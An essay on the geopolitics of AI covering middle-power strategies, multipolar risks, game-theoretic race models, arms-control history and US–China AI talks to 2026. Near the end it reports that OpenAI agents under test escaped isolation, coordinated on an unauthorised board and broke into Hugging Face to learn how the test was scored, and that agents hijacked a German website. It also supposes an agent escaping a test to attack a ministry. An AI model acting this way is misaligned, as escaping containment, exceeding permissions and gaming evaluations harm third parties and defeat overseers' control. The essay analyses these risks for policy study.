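| Japan | Support for chips and AI, announced in November 2024 | At least 10 trillion yen (about $65 billion) by the 2030 financial year |
| South Korea | AI budget for 2026 | About 10 trillion won ($7 billion) |
| Kazakhstan | "Data center valley", agreed in 2026 | Up to $10 billion |

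These sums measure different things, so they cannot be ranked. India's is public money, for example, while the French figure is mostly promises by companies and funds. Even so, Europe's whole target is smaller than what private investors put into American AI in 2025 alone.

Most of the programmes also rely on American technology. In October 2025 Nvidia agreed to supply more than 260,000 chips to South Korea's government and companies. Google announced the same month that it would invest $15 billion in an Indian data centre hub, 12 times the budget of the IndiaAI Mission. Such deals give a country more computing power, but they don't make it independent, because the US government can restrict new chips and the supplier can end its services.

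Several middle powers are nevertheless training their own models. In 2025, South Korea chose five teams to compete to build national models, and India chose the start-up Sarvam to build one for Indian languages. France has the strongest company, Mistral, whose October 2026 model outperformed some advanced Chinese ones, according to the Associated Press. The Dutch company ASML invested €1.3 billion in Mistral in September 2025, an early example of European countries combining different strengths.

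Sanctions make it hard for Russia to buy advanced chips, and its main models come from two domestic companies, Sberbank and Yandex. At the end of 2024, Vladimir Putin ordered his government and Sberbank to work more closely with China on AI, and Russia later became a founder of the Chinese-led World AI Cooperation Organization. But Russia has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals, so other powers cannot ignore it. According to Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026), Donald Trump planned to meet Putin and Xi Jinping together in Shenzhen in November 2026. Competition among many powers could therefore include a state that is weak in AI but able to threaten nuclear war to stop another power from winning.

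### What middle powers can do

A middle power can depend on one of the two leaders, deal with both, pool its resources with other middle powers, or join them in pressing for limits. Many are doing more than one.

#### Depending on one leader

The United Arab Emirates has tied much of its AI industry to the United States. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) treats this as a sensible bargain that used the country's money and energy to get advanced models and a large data centre. But it warns that a junior partner has few options if the superpower's priorities change, and advises countries to get written guarantees of access.

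*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* calls this strategy the "Vassal's Wager" and is much more pessimistic about it. For the wager to succeed, the patron has to win the race, avoid a major war, keep control of its AI and then respect its partner's sovereignty. If the chance of winning is 60 percent, and each of the other conditions has an 80 percent chance once the earlier ones are met, the wager has only about a 31 percent chance of success. The wager looks better if AI progress levels off, because the patron may never become strong enough to ignore its partner.

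A Forethought essay suggests that the middle powers should demand a slowdown and, if that fails, ask the United States to design its superintelligence to refuse to crush them. That design would protect them only if they could check how the system had been trained and be sure that the United States would not retrain or replace it later.

#### Hedging between the two

Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica and the Chinese-led organisation about three weeks apart in the summer of 2026. It has minerals and cheap electricity that both sides want. Japan hedges more cautiously. According to Chatham House, Japan relies on Nvidia and American cloud companies while investing in Japanese-language models for government services. A Japanese professor told the Associated Press that Japan would also accept cheaper Chinese models for lower-risk uses.

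Hedging takes skilled staff who can make different countries' systems work together. It also annoys suppliers. The US State Department has said that countries can't be trusted partners in Pax Silica while "substantively engaging" in initiatives that promote a competing vision. If Washington enforces this, Kazakhstan may have to choose between Pax Silica and those initiatives.

#### Pooling resources

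Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that middle powers can preserve a meaningful choice of technology if they act together. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, proposes small partnerships in which members contribute different strengths. Britain and Norway took a modest step in this direction in November 2026, when they agreed to explore cooperation on computing infrastructure, military AI and safety testing (Cabinet Office, *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*).

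A larger pool needs more trust, because its members have to decide where to put the data centres, who may use the model in a war and what happens if one of them leaves. Chatham House points out that even the members of the European Union, which has the most developed arrangements, depend overwhelmingly on American cloud companies. It expects pooling to give the EU some autonomy but not a place at the frontier.

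#### Pressing the leaders for limits

In September 2026 Norway and Finland led 20 countries and the European Commission in signing *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, which the Finnish president's office published. The signatories want mandatory testing before developers release their most capable models. They also want UN members to explore an international institution that could bring states together when a model crosses a dangerous threshold. France, Britain, India, Japan and South Korea did not sign.

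Leaders from 31 countries joined a follow-up meeting in October, according to Calea Europeană's *Dan Neculăescu* (2026). In November, France launched its own call. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies as signatories. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French announcement set no timetable or penalties.

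*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, a follow-up to *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, proposes something much tougher, a treaty that would take effect once its members had at least 20 percent of both the world's GDP and its population. The EU and India together would just meet both conditions. Members would restrict trade in AI hardware, software and services with outsiders, and impose heavier sanctions as an outsider's research became more dangerous. In extreme cases, they could treat that research like an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence.

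The plan is intended to get each superpower to join eventually in order to isolate the other. However, members would have to give up imported AI services early on, when many have no good substitute. Anton Leicht and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told the Associated Press that access to advanced AI for countries such as Britain and Germany "depends on the whims of policymakers in Washington and Beijing". Such countries would struggle to threaten the superpowers, at least until they had pooled enough resources to manage without them.

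### What could make many powers unstable

If several of these efforts succeeded, the United States, China, a European bloc, India and Russia might all have advanced AI. These five would form ten pairs of rivals, compared with one pair in a two-power world. If the United States and China were the only two powers, a hotline between Washington and Beijing could help with most AI accidents. With five powers, an Indian AI agent might escape from a test and break into a Russian ministry's computers, and the two governments might have no agreed way to establish that it was an accident.

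Alliances could also shift the balance quickly. If the United States had 60 percent of the world's compute, China 30 percent and a Gulf state 10 percent, an American camp that included the Gulf state would lead by 70 to 30. If the Gulf state changed sides, the lead would fall to 60 to 40 without anyone building a data centre. Washington could then stop supplying chips and software, so the Gulf state's compute would lose value over time. But remote access to compute can change hands in a day, much faster than an army can move, and governments might fear a sudden switch.

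Close partners can drag each other into disputes. The proposed treaty against superintelligence would make members escalate "in unison", so that no single member bears all the retaliation. This would make their threats more believable, but a member with little interest in a dispute might be drawn into a trade war or even an armed conflict. Without such a commitment, states might free-ride. If four powers thought that a fifth was training a dangerous system, each might wait for another to take the risk of stopping it.

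Regional rivalries would add to the dangers. India and Pakistan fought for four days in May 2025, and both used large numbers of drones. India has since signed the American-led San Francisco Declaration, while Pakistan is a founder of the Chinese-led organisation. As long as both depend on foreign AI, Washington and Beijing can try to restrain them by withholding it. If India had its own advanced models, it would be harder to restrain, and Pakistan would have more reason to ask China for help keeping up.

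Weaker states may also leave more decisions to machines. According to African Futures and Innovation, Ukrainian officials announced in April 2026 that Russian soldiers had surrendered to an assault by ground robots and drones without any Ukrainian infantry. Replacing soldiers with machines makes sense for a country that is short of troops, and people can still control the machines. Letting machines decide when to fire is more dangerous. South Korea, for example, has a shrinking army and a capital within range of North Korean artillery. If it feared that a first strike would destroy its command posts, it might let an automated system respond before anyone could check whether the attack was real.

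### A sabotaged data centre

Suppose someone breaks into the cooling controls of a large American data centre and ruins its chips three weeks before an important training run is due to finish. Investigators conclude that the damage was deliberate and that a state was responsible.

In a world of two AI powers, American officials would immediately suspect China of an attack. China would know this, so it would have a strong reason not to attack unless it was ready for retaliation. If it did attack, the two governments would at least know whom to negotiate with. But losing the training run might put the United States behind China, so Washington would be under pressure to damage a Chinese data centre in return. If a criminal group was responsible, China would probably get the blame anyway.

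With five AI powers, there are four foreign suspects. If all four are equally likely at first, each has a 25 percent chance of being responsible. Investigators then find code that is eight times as likely to appear if India was responsible than if any of the others was. The probability that India did it rises to:

8 / (8 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 73%

If the United States retaliates against India, there is a 27 percent chance that India is innocent. To be 95 percent sure that India was responsible, the United States would need evidence 57 times as likely to appear if India was responsible as if it was not. A cautious government might therefore do nothing, and a saboteur that expected this would have less to fear. A government that acted on weaker evidence would deter more attacks but start more conflicts by mistake.

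A saboteur could also plant evidence against someone else. The malware that disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea contained false clues pointing to North Korea. The United States charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack more than two years later. Open-weight models could make such deception easier because several states might use the same model to write attack code, leaving fewer differences for investigators to find.

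False clues are more dangerous with five powers because one of them might want two others to fight. Cold War strategists used the term "catalytic war" for a conflict that a third party provokes between two others. In this example, Russia might sabotage the American data centre and leave traces of Indian code. A fight would weaken both the United States and India, and Russia would gain on them.

Uncertainty could also prevent a war. Losing one training run would matter less to the United States if China were not its only rival, and investigators would have more reason to take their time. So sabotage might be more common among five powers than between two, but a smaller share of attacks might lead to retaliation.

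### Whether many powers would be safer

One argument for having many powers is that a single winner would be dangerous. *AGI governance through multi sovereign deterrence* warns that whoever develops AGI first could give great power to unelected people, or use automated armies and bureaucracies to make authoritarian rule last. Several independent powers could resist a state that did this, and an ally of one power could turn to another if its patron became abusive.

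African Futures and Innovation notes that nuclear weapons were used only when a single country had them. This is a reason to avoid a monopoly, but it doesn't show that five powers are better than two. The programme favours rough equality between the United States and China, which it thinks would make an agreement on AI easier. One of five contenders could also still win if automated research let a small early lead grow. Having many powers would protect against dominance only if the others could keep up with the leader, or deter it without keeping up, as North Korea does.

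Supporters can also argue that each state would have less reason to launch a decisive strike. Suppose equal contenders are racing for a single prize and one cripples another without being harmed itself. The remaining contenders then have equal chances of winning.

| Contenders | Chance of winning before the strike | Chance afterwards | Attacker's gain | Possible combinations of attacker and target |
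|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 100% | 50 points | 2 |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 17 points | 6 |
| 5 | 20% | 25% | 5 points | 20 |

With five contenders, an attacker gains only a tenth as much as it would with two. But there are ten times as many combinations of attacker and target, so the gains from all possible strikes add up to the same total. Which effect matters more depends on how much an attacker must gain for an attack to be worthwhile. A gain of 5 points may not justify a bombing campaign, but it could justify a cheap, secret cyberattack, and the attacker would be harder to identify.

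The argument is weaker if one state is well ahead. If the leader has a 60 percent chance of winning and four followers have 10 percent each, crippling the leader raises each follower's chance to 25 percent. That 15-point gain is three times what an attacker would get if all five were equal. But each follower would gain just as much if another one attacked, so all of them might wait.

More powers could also mean more mediators. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology, uses the term "swing countries" for those that both leaders want to win over. Being courted by both gives these countries some influence. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) considers how such states might act as brokers in AI governance, which it describes as fragmented, with overlapping institutions and competing agendas. A broker could carry messages between the leaders or host talks when neither wanted to meet on the other's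 territory.

But a mediator doesn't need to be a great power. Norway hosted secret talks between Israelis and Palestinians in the 1990s, and Qatar hosted talks between the United States and the Taliban. Norway and Finland organised their AI appeal without leading models of their own. A country can therefore mediate in a two-power world too, if the two powers let it deal with both of them. If it became an AI power, it might have more influence, but the others would have more reason to see it as a competitor.

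None of these arguments addresses accidents, and in most of the race models the risk of disaster rises with the number of developers. With five powers, more governments would also have to agree before anyone slowed down. The case for many powers is therefore strongest if the main danger is domination by one state and the weaker powers have enough protection to avoid racing, and much weaker if the main danger is an AI system that nobody can control.

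## When rivals restrain themselves against a common danger

Two AI powers would find it easier than five to agree to slow down, but if they distrust each other, a shared danger may not be enough to make them hold back. If each would do better by racing while the other waits, both will race, even if both would prefer that neither did.

### Two kinds of dilemma

Game theorists call this situation a prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two suspects whom the police question separately. Each gets a lighter sentence by betraying the other, whatever the other does. So both talk, and both serve longer than if both had kept quiet.

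A trust dilemma, or stag hunt, works differently. In the Rousseau story it is based on, hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but any of them can catch a hare alone. Every hunter prefers a share of the stag and leaves his post only if he fears that the others will leave theirs. States in a trust dilemma would likewise rather hold back together than race alone.

The danger of a technology can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma. Suppose two states are deciding whether to race to superintelligence. If both hold back, each gets 6, and if both race, each gets 2. If only one races, the state that holds back gets 0, while the state that races gets 10 if it keeps control of its system and 0 if it doesn't. The expected payoff of racing alone is therefore 10 multiplied by the probability of keeping control.

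| A state's choice | If its rival holds back | If its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 6 | 0 |
| Race, with an 80% chance of keeping control | 8 | 2 |
| Race, with a 50% chance of keeping control | 5 | 2 |

At 80 percent, racing is better whatever the rival does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. At 50 percent, racing alone is worth less than mutual restraint, and the choice depends on trust. If the rival holds back with probability *q*, restraint is worth 6*q* and racing is worth 5*q* + 2(1 − *q*). Restraint is at least as good when:

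6*q* ≥ 5*q* + 2(1 − *q*)

This simplifies to *q* ≥ 2/3, so the state should hold back if it thinks its rival is at least two-thirds likely to do the same.

If the state had a 55 percent chance of keeping control, it would need to be 80 percent confident in its rival for restraint to be worthwhile. With a 30 percent chance, 40 percent confidence would be enough. If the chance of keeping control were above 60 percent, restraint would not be worthwhile however much the state trusted its rival.

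The harm of being left behind matters too. If holding back alone were worth −4 instead of 0, a state with a 50 percent chance of keeping control would need to be 86 percent confident that its rival would hold back before doing so itself. The game would still be a trust dilemma, but a government that dreaded defeat might race even against a fairly trustworthy rival.

### The argument of *The Manhattan Trap*

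In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. They think the case for racing depends on two beliefs: that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and act rationally to survive. They do not defend either belief, but give three reasons why anyone who holds both should expect a race to be disastrous.

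The most immediate danger is a preventive attack by a rival that fears for its survival. Better security would not remove this danger, because a rival that could not steal the leader's work would have more reason to attack. If spies could steal it, the rival would keep up and the lead would disappear. The rival might hold off if it thought it could still win, but the race would then be so close that neither side would have time to spare for safety.

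A state could also lose control of an AI system it built. A system that could defeat the strongest armies could defeat its own country's army too. Katzke and Futerman add that a decisive advantage would require AI to improve extremely quickly, because otherwise rivals would catch up or intervene. Such speed would leave little time to develop ways of controlling the system.

The remaining danger is that whoever controlled the system would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign states. An American project to protect democracy from China might therefore end democracy in the United States.

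As an illustration, Katzke and Futerman value mutual restraint at 10, racing alone at 2, mutual racing at 1 and holding back alone at 0. A state should then hold back if it thinks there is at least a one in nine chance that its rival will. This is why they believe that verification could work even if it were far from perfect. But the threshold is low because of the large gap between 10 and 2, which reflects their judgment of how bad a race would be rather than a measurement.

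Their argument is strongest against people who expect superintelligence to bring total victory but dismiss the risk of war or loss of control. It is weaker as a prediction of what governments will do, because governments act on their own estimates of the danger, and one overconfident government is enough to start a race that the other would have preferred to avoid. Suppose that in the worked example Washington thinks it has an 80 percent chance of keeping control, while Beijing puts its own chance at 50 percent. Washington will race whatever Beijing does. If Beijing knows this, it will race too, because 2 is better than 0.

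The danger at home may not deter the people who decide either. A president or party leader who expected to control the system might see concentrated power as a benefit. China's leaders have no liberal democracy to lose, though they might fear that a company or a rival faction would gain control.

Governments might also race for a large but not decisive advantage, which is all they could gain if Fearon is right about nuclear deterrence. Rivals would then have less reason to attack, though Katzke and Futerman could answer that governments would have less reason to race too. They also say that a country can pursue a general lead in technology without racing to superintelligence. But a rival may struggle to tell the two apart, and MAIM faces the same difficulty.

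### When racing alone would pay

Other models help identify what would have to change to make restraint attractive. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) let two countries choose between a careful pace and a faster one that gives less priority to reducing risks. One of them is certain to build AGI in this model, so restraint means building it more slowly rather than giving it up.

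Building AGI first is worth *A* and coming second is worth *B*. If either country speeds up, both bear a cost *c* from the added danger. If only one speeds up, the careful country wins with probability *x*, which is less than one half. Speeding up while the other stays careful pays if:

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

The left-hand side is the increase in the chance of winning multiplied by the advantage of coming first. If *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.3, it is 16. A danger that lowers each country's payoff by 10 leaves them in a prisoner's dilemma, while one that lowers it by 20 creates a trust dilemma. If rushing helped less, so that *x* was 0.45, the left-hand side would be only 4, and the smaller danger would be enough to create a trust dilemma. A credible promise to share the benefits of AGI would have a similar effect, because it would make coming second less bad.

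Abraham and colleagues also consider a race that lasts for many rounds. Even in a prisoner's dilemma, rivals can sometimes keep each other restrained by threatening to race from then on if either cheats. But AGI could arrive before the other side had time to respond to the cheating.

Suppose each round is a year, speeding up alone adds 16 to a country's expected payoff from AGI, and the shared danger subtracts 4. In each year without AGI, a country gets 3 if both are careful, 2 if both rush and 4 if it rushes alone. By their formula, the threat maintains restraint only if the chance of AGI arriving in any year is below about 30 percent. A deal that works while AGI looks distant could therefore collapse as AGI approaches, when the temptation to cut corners is also likely to grow.

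*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum essay, instead assumes that nothing changes if both sides hold back. On that assumption, if a catastrophe is *m* times as bad as winning is good, a state would rather hold back than race alone when the probability of catastrophe is above 1/(1 + *m*). When *m* is 9, that threshold is 10 percent.

The essay is a reply to Hunter Ash, who argued that the logic of deterrence fails for AI unless the chance of disaster is "well north of 50%". His figure would be about right only if leaders thought a catastrophe would be no worse than victory would be good. Some may value victory very highly, and one reader of the essay pointed out that a leader might hope superintelligence would let him live almost forever. Most leaders would probably still regard human extinction as much worse than losing a race, but the risk they would accept also depends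 on how much they value winning.

### Jervis on cooperation between frightened states

Jervis, in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), explained why fear sometimes leads states to arm and sometimes leaves room for agreement. Cooperation is more likely when a state loses little by being cheated and gains little by cheating, when mutual restraint is very valuable and mutual hostility very harmful, and when each side expects the other to cooperate. In the worked example, the first four conditions would mean raising the 0, lowering the payoff from racing alone, raising the 6 and lowering the 2.

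Jervis also argued that the severity of the security dilemma depends partly on whether military technology favours attack or defence, and whether it lets states tell offensive preparations from defensive ones.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Preparations look alike | States threaten each other even if they only want safety | States alarm each other, but both can still be secure |
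| Preparations look different | States can show peaceful aims, but aggression is tempting | States can protect themselves without alarming others |

A race to a decisive advantage would favour attack, and general-purpose data centres look much alike from outside, which is the most dangerous combination. Katzke and Futerman are more optimistic about controlling superintelligence than AI in general. They draw on work by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who find that arms control is easiest when states can distinguish a technology's military uses from its civilian ones and when the technology is not widely used in the economy. A superintelligence project would stand out because it would need the largest data centres, and no economy would depend on superintelligence before it existed.

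Inspectors also have to see enough to confirm that a state is complying without learning how to attack it, a problem Vaynman studied with Andrew Coe. Katzke and Futerman suggest keeping the largest training clusters away from the computers that run military AI. They admit that more efficient algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would make a superintelligence project harder to distinguish. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. An agreement might therefore be easiest to check in its first years.

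Some cooperation needs very little trust. Rendall and colleagues argue that every state has a reason to share solutions to misalignment, because no state wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that make it harder to use a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The United States did not need a promise in return, because better Soviet control over its own weapons made Americans safer.

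Such sharing has limits. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* describes Jeffrey Ding's finding, from his work on American nuclear-safety cooperation with Russia and China, that complex technologies require more trust because helping with them can expose secrets. The model by Stafford and colleagues shows that safer AI could also encourage faster deployment.

### Relative gains and the number of states

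Realists such as Waltz and Joseph Grieco object that states care about how much they gain compared with their rivals, because a partner may later become an enemy. Even a modest concern of this kind could turn the trust dilemma back into a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a state adds to its own payoff a fraction *r* of its lead over its rival. Racing alone with a 50 percent chance of keeping control is then worth 5 + 5*r*. Mutual restraint is still worth 6, since it gives neither side a lead. If *r* is above 0.2, the state prefers to race alone.

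The political scientist Duncan Snidal found in 1991 that concern about relative gains seriously hinders cooperation mainly when there are only two states, and that this effect weakens quickly as the number of states grows. For example, a trade deal might give one state 3 and its partner 4. If they are the only two states, and the first cares only about its relative position, it will refuse because it would fall 1 behind. With five states, it would fall 1 behind its partner but gain 3 on each of the other three, so it would accept.

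Snidal's finding is a good reply to the claim that relative gains block cooperation everywhere, but it doesn't transfer easily to AI restraint. In the trade deal, outsiders get nothing, but if several states stopped building dangerous AI, outsiders would be safer too. An outsider that kept building would also gain relative to the states that had stopped. The finding fits agreements that reserve some benefits for members, such as access to chips.

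Restraint is also less reliable when there are more powers. If one defector is enough to spoil it and each rival independently has a 90 percent chance of holding back, a state in a two-power world has a 90 percent chance of successful restraint. That is well above the two-thirds it needs when its chance of keeping control is 50 percent. With five powers, all four rivals have to hold back, and the chance falls to 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent, just below that threshold. Four powers would meet it, and so would five if each rival were 91 percent reliable.

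The result depends heavily on the assumption that the powers decide independently. An AI accident that frightened one government might frighten all of them. If such an event made either all four rivals hold back or none of them, the chance would stay at 0.90.

Leading powers might also enforce limits on the rest. Suppose two leaders agree to hold back and use their control over chips to make each of three other powers 98 percent likely to comply. If each leader thinks the other is 90 percent reliable, it would put the chance of successful restraint at 0.9 × 0.98³, or about 85 percent, only slightly below the 90 percent it would expect if there were just two powers. But the leaders would have to cooperate with each other first, and the others might see the limits as a way to keep them weak.

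### Why great powers may fail to act

Nathan Sears, who studied how great powers respond to threats to all humanity, pointed out a puzzle for realists, who hold that states put their own survival first. No state can survive human extinction, yet great powers have often failed to remove dangers that could cause it. Sears attributed much of this failure to their rivalry, which leads governments to put national security before the security of humanity.

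Katzke and Futerman reply that such behaviour can be consistent with realism. In their example, the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10 percent risk of a loss of control that threatens human survival. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence, which it regards as equally bad. Because it is concerned only with its own survival, it takes the smaller risk and builds superintelligence. The same reasoning would favour restraint if it thought the chance of China building superintelligence was only 5 percent.

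The reply explains how a rational government could gamble with everyone's lives, but Sears's worry remains. A government may never get good enough evidence about its rival to choose restraint, and it may also grow used to the danger. Rendall and colleagues think the long absence of nuclear war has led states to behave as if deterrence will never fail.

### Four attempts at restraint

#### The Baruch Plan of 1946

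In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations under which an international authority would control uranium and run all dangerous nuclear activities. The United States feared that the Soviet Union would cheat, so it offered to give up its bombs only after the authority was working. The Soviet Union feared a lasting American monopoly and foreign inspectors inside its closed society. It wanted the United States to destroy its bombs first.

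The authority's inspectors could have checked the mines and factories they were allowed to visit, but they would have had no satellites to help find hidden ones. Negotiations failed. The Soviet Union had been working on its own bomb throughout and tested one in 1949.

Whichever plan they followed, one of the two countries would have had to give up something important before knowing whether the other would keep its promise. They also began from unequal positions. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* reviews work by RAND researchers, who conclude that rivals are unlikely to see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's advantage. China might object for the same reason to an American plan to freeze AI development while the United States was ahead.

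Both sides feared nuclear war, but not enough to overcome their fear of each other. The attempt still shows that fear can change what governments will discuss. According to the same review, Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe find that officials between 1944 and 1951 seriously considered ideas that would normally have seemed naive.

#### The hotline and test-ban treaty of 1963

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive. Both governments feared that a misunderstanding could start a nuclear war, and the following June they agreed to set up a direct teleprinter link. Neither had to reveal its weapons or trust the other to disarm, and neither could gain much by cheating. The leaders used the link during the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, and the two countries later added satellite connections.

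The test-ban treaty required more of its parties. People in many countries feared radioactive fallout, and the American and Soviet governments also wanted to make it harder for other states to develop bombs. In August 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Each could detect most such tests from outside the others' territory, for example by sampling the air for radioactive dust.

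Underground tests were harder to tell apart from earthquakes, so the United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet soil. The Soviet Union would accept only two or three, and the negotiators therefore left underground tests out of the treaty. The three countries stopped testing above ground but continued testing underground, so the treaty reduced fallout without ending the arms race.

France and China refused to sign. France tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980, yet the ban among the other three survived. This is evidence that one defector does not always spoil restraint. The superpowers could tolerate French and Chinese tests because they were far ahead and a few more explosions did limited harm. A single state that built an uncontrollable superintelligence would be much harder to tolerate.

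#### The non-proliferation treaty of 1968

By the 1960s, both superpowers feared a world with many nuclear states. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that there might be 15 to 25 of them in the 1970s, and Moscow was especially worried about a nuclear-armed West Germany. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, in return for help with civilian nuclear power and a promise from the nuclear states to negotiate disarmament.

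Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency could check the nuclear material that states declared, but they were much less able to find secret sites. Iraq ran a hidden weapons programme in the 1980s despite belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Even so, only nine states have nuclear weapons today.

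The leading powers did much of the enforcement. The United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan, which relied on its protection, to abandon their nuclear weapons programmes. In 1977 the Soviet Union spotted what looked like preparations for a nuclear test in South Africa and alerted the United States. South Africa called off the test under pressure, though it secretly built six bombs before giving them up. The two superpowers could therefore cooperate against the spread of nuclear weapons despite their hostility, and many states did not decide independently whether to build them.

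But the superpowers were mainly restraining other states, and the Soviet arsenal kept growing until the 1980s. The RAND researchers think the treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and saw that both would benefit from limiting the number of nuclear states. They doubt that a similar agreement on AI is likely until the major powers agree on what stability would mean.

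#### The biological weapons ban of 1972

The United States ended its biological weapons programme in 1969. It already had nuclear weapons and did not want poorer states to acquire a cheap alternative. In 1972, it joined the Soviet Union, Britain and many other countries in signing a treaty that banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. Disease could spread back to the state that released it, so the signatories seemed to have a strong common interest in the ban.

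The treaty had no inspectors. A state that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union then greatly expanded its secret programme, using an apparently civilian organisation called Biopreparat as cover. The programme employed tens of thousands of people and worked on smallpox, plague and anthrax. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The Russian president Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation only in 1992.

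The United States kept its promise, and the ban still makes it harder for any government to openly defend having such weapons. But Soviet cheating counts strongly against the idea that a common danger produces restraint by itself. Soviet leaders may have thought that being the only side with these weapons was worth the risk, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Some Soviet officials also assumed that the Americans were cheating, and in a trust dilemma that belief would have been enough reason to cheat.

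Katzke and Futerman suggest that states could build much of the necessary trust by showing each other that they are rational. But the United States gave up its biological weapons for sound reasons and said so publicly, and this did not stop the Soviet programme. Their argument about visibility is more convincing, because a superintelligence project would, for now, need enormous data centres, while a weapons laboratory can be hidden inside a vaccine factory. As long as superintelligence projects need such large facilities, the test ban is a more hopeful precedent for AI than the ban on biological weapons.

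## What has been agreed on AI danger and what could be verified

Governments have discussed AI danger at international meetings since 2023. The United States and China now have a dialogue on AI, a plan for a channel to report AI incidents and two understandings about keeping humans in control of weapons. They have not agreed to limit how capable an AI system either country may build.

### From Bletchley to the United Nations

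In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain. The declaration warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and its signatories resolved to work together on the risks. It did not require anyone to test a model, report an accident or delay a release. This consensus soon weakened. China did not sign the ministers' statement at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, and the United States and Britain refused to sign the statement at the Paris summit in February 2025.

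American and Chinese officials also met in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch, because the United States sent technical experts while China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials. Their aims seem to have differed too. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China saw the talks largely as a way to steady the whole relationship, much like earlier climate talks, while the United States treated them as specialised work on AI risk. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes the results as modest.

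In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, this was the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries before the summits of 2026. Neither gave up much, since neither had announced any plan to let a machine launch nuclear weapons, and the United States, Britain and France had already made the same commitment in 2022 without asking China for anything in return. Neither side can inspect the other's command system to check compliance. The statement also leaves room for AI that detects an attack or recommends a response, because a president with six minutes to act on a machine's warning is still formally in control.

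The United Nations has brought in many more countries. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a yearly dialogue among governments and a scientific panel of 40 experts to summarise the evidence on AI's risks and benefits. The panel cannot tell governments what to do and covers only non-military AI. The United States voted against appointing its members in February 2026. The panel could still be useful, because a government's willingness to hold back depends heavily on how likely it thinks a catastrophe is, and rivals may find it easier to believe an estimate that neither of them wrote.

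### What brought Washington and Beijing back to the table

The Geneva talks ended after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. His administration had little interest in them until the spring of 2026, when Anthropic revealed its Mythos model. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that shared alarm over Mythos led officials to explore an emergency channel before Trump's visit to Beijing in May. At that summit, Trump and Xi agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI (Zhu, 2026, *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table*).

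Two months later, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and data. The testing organisation METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had supposedly isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the attack's main purpose was to find out how the test was scored.

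The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. If the victim had been a Chinese company, Beijing would have had good reason to suspect the US government for at least four days. American officials could not have corrected the mistake, because they would not have known who was responsible either.

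Trump and Xi had already decided in May to hold talks, so the breach cannot explain that decision, but it did make the danger more concrete. OpenAI agents had also hijacked a German website in the spring and turned it into a bulletin board for other agents, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint. Both governments feared losing control of AI, but they also feared each other. Washington had less cooperative motives for talking, too. It feared that a Chinese model as good as Mythos would carry out cyberattacks, and it wanted to complain that Chinese companies were distilling American models.

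### The terms of September 2026

The first AI talks under Trump took place in September as part of a round of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American side. Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* reports that Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, had expected little from a first meeting beyond some basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model.

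Putting AI into the trade talks meant that senior officials who already met regularly would discuss it, but it also made the AI talks vulnerable to other disputes. The trade truce between the two countries runs only until 10 January 2027, and a quarrel over tariffs or chips could interrupt the AI talks when they are most needed.

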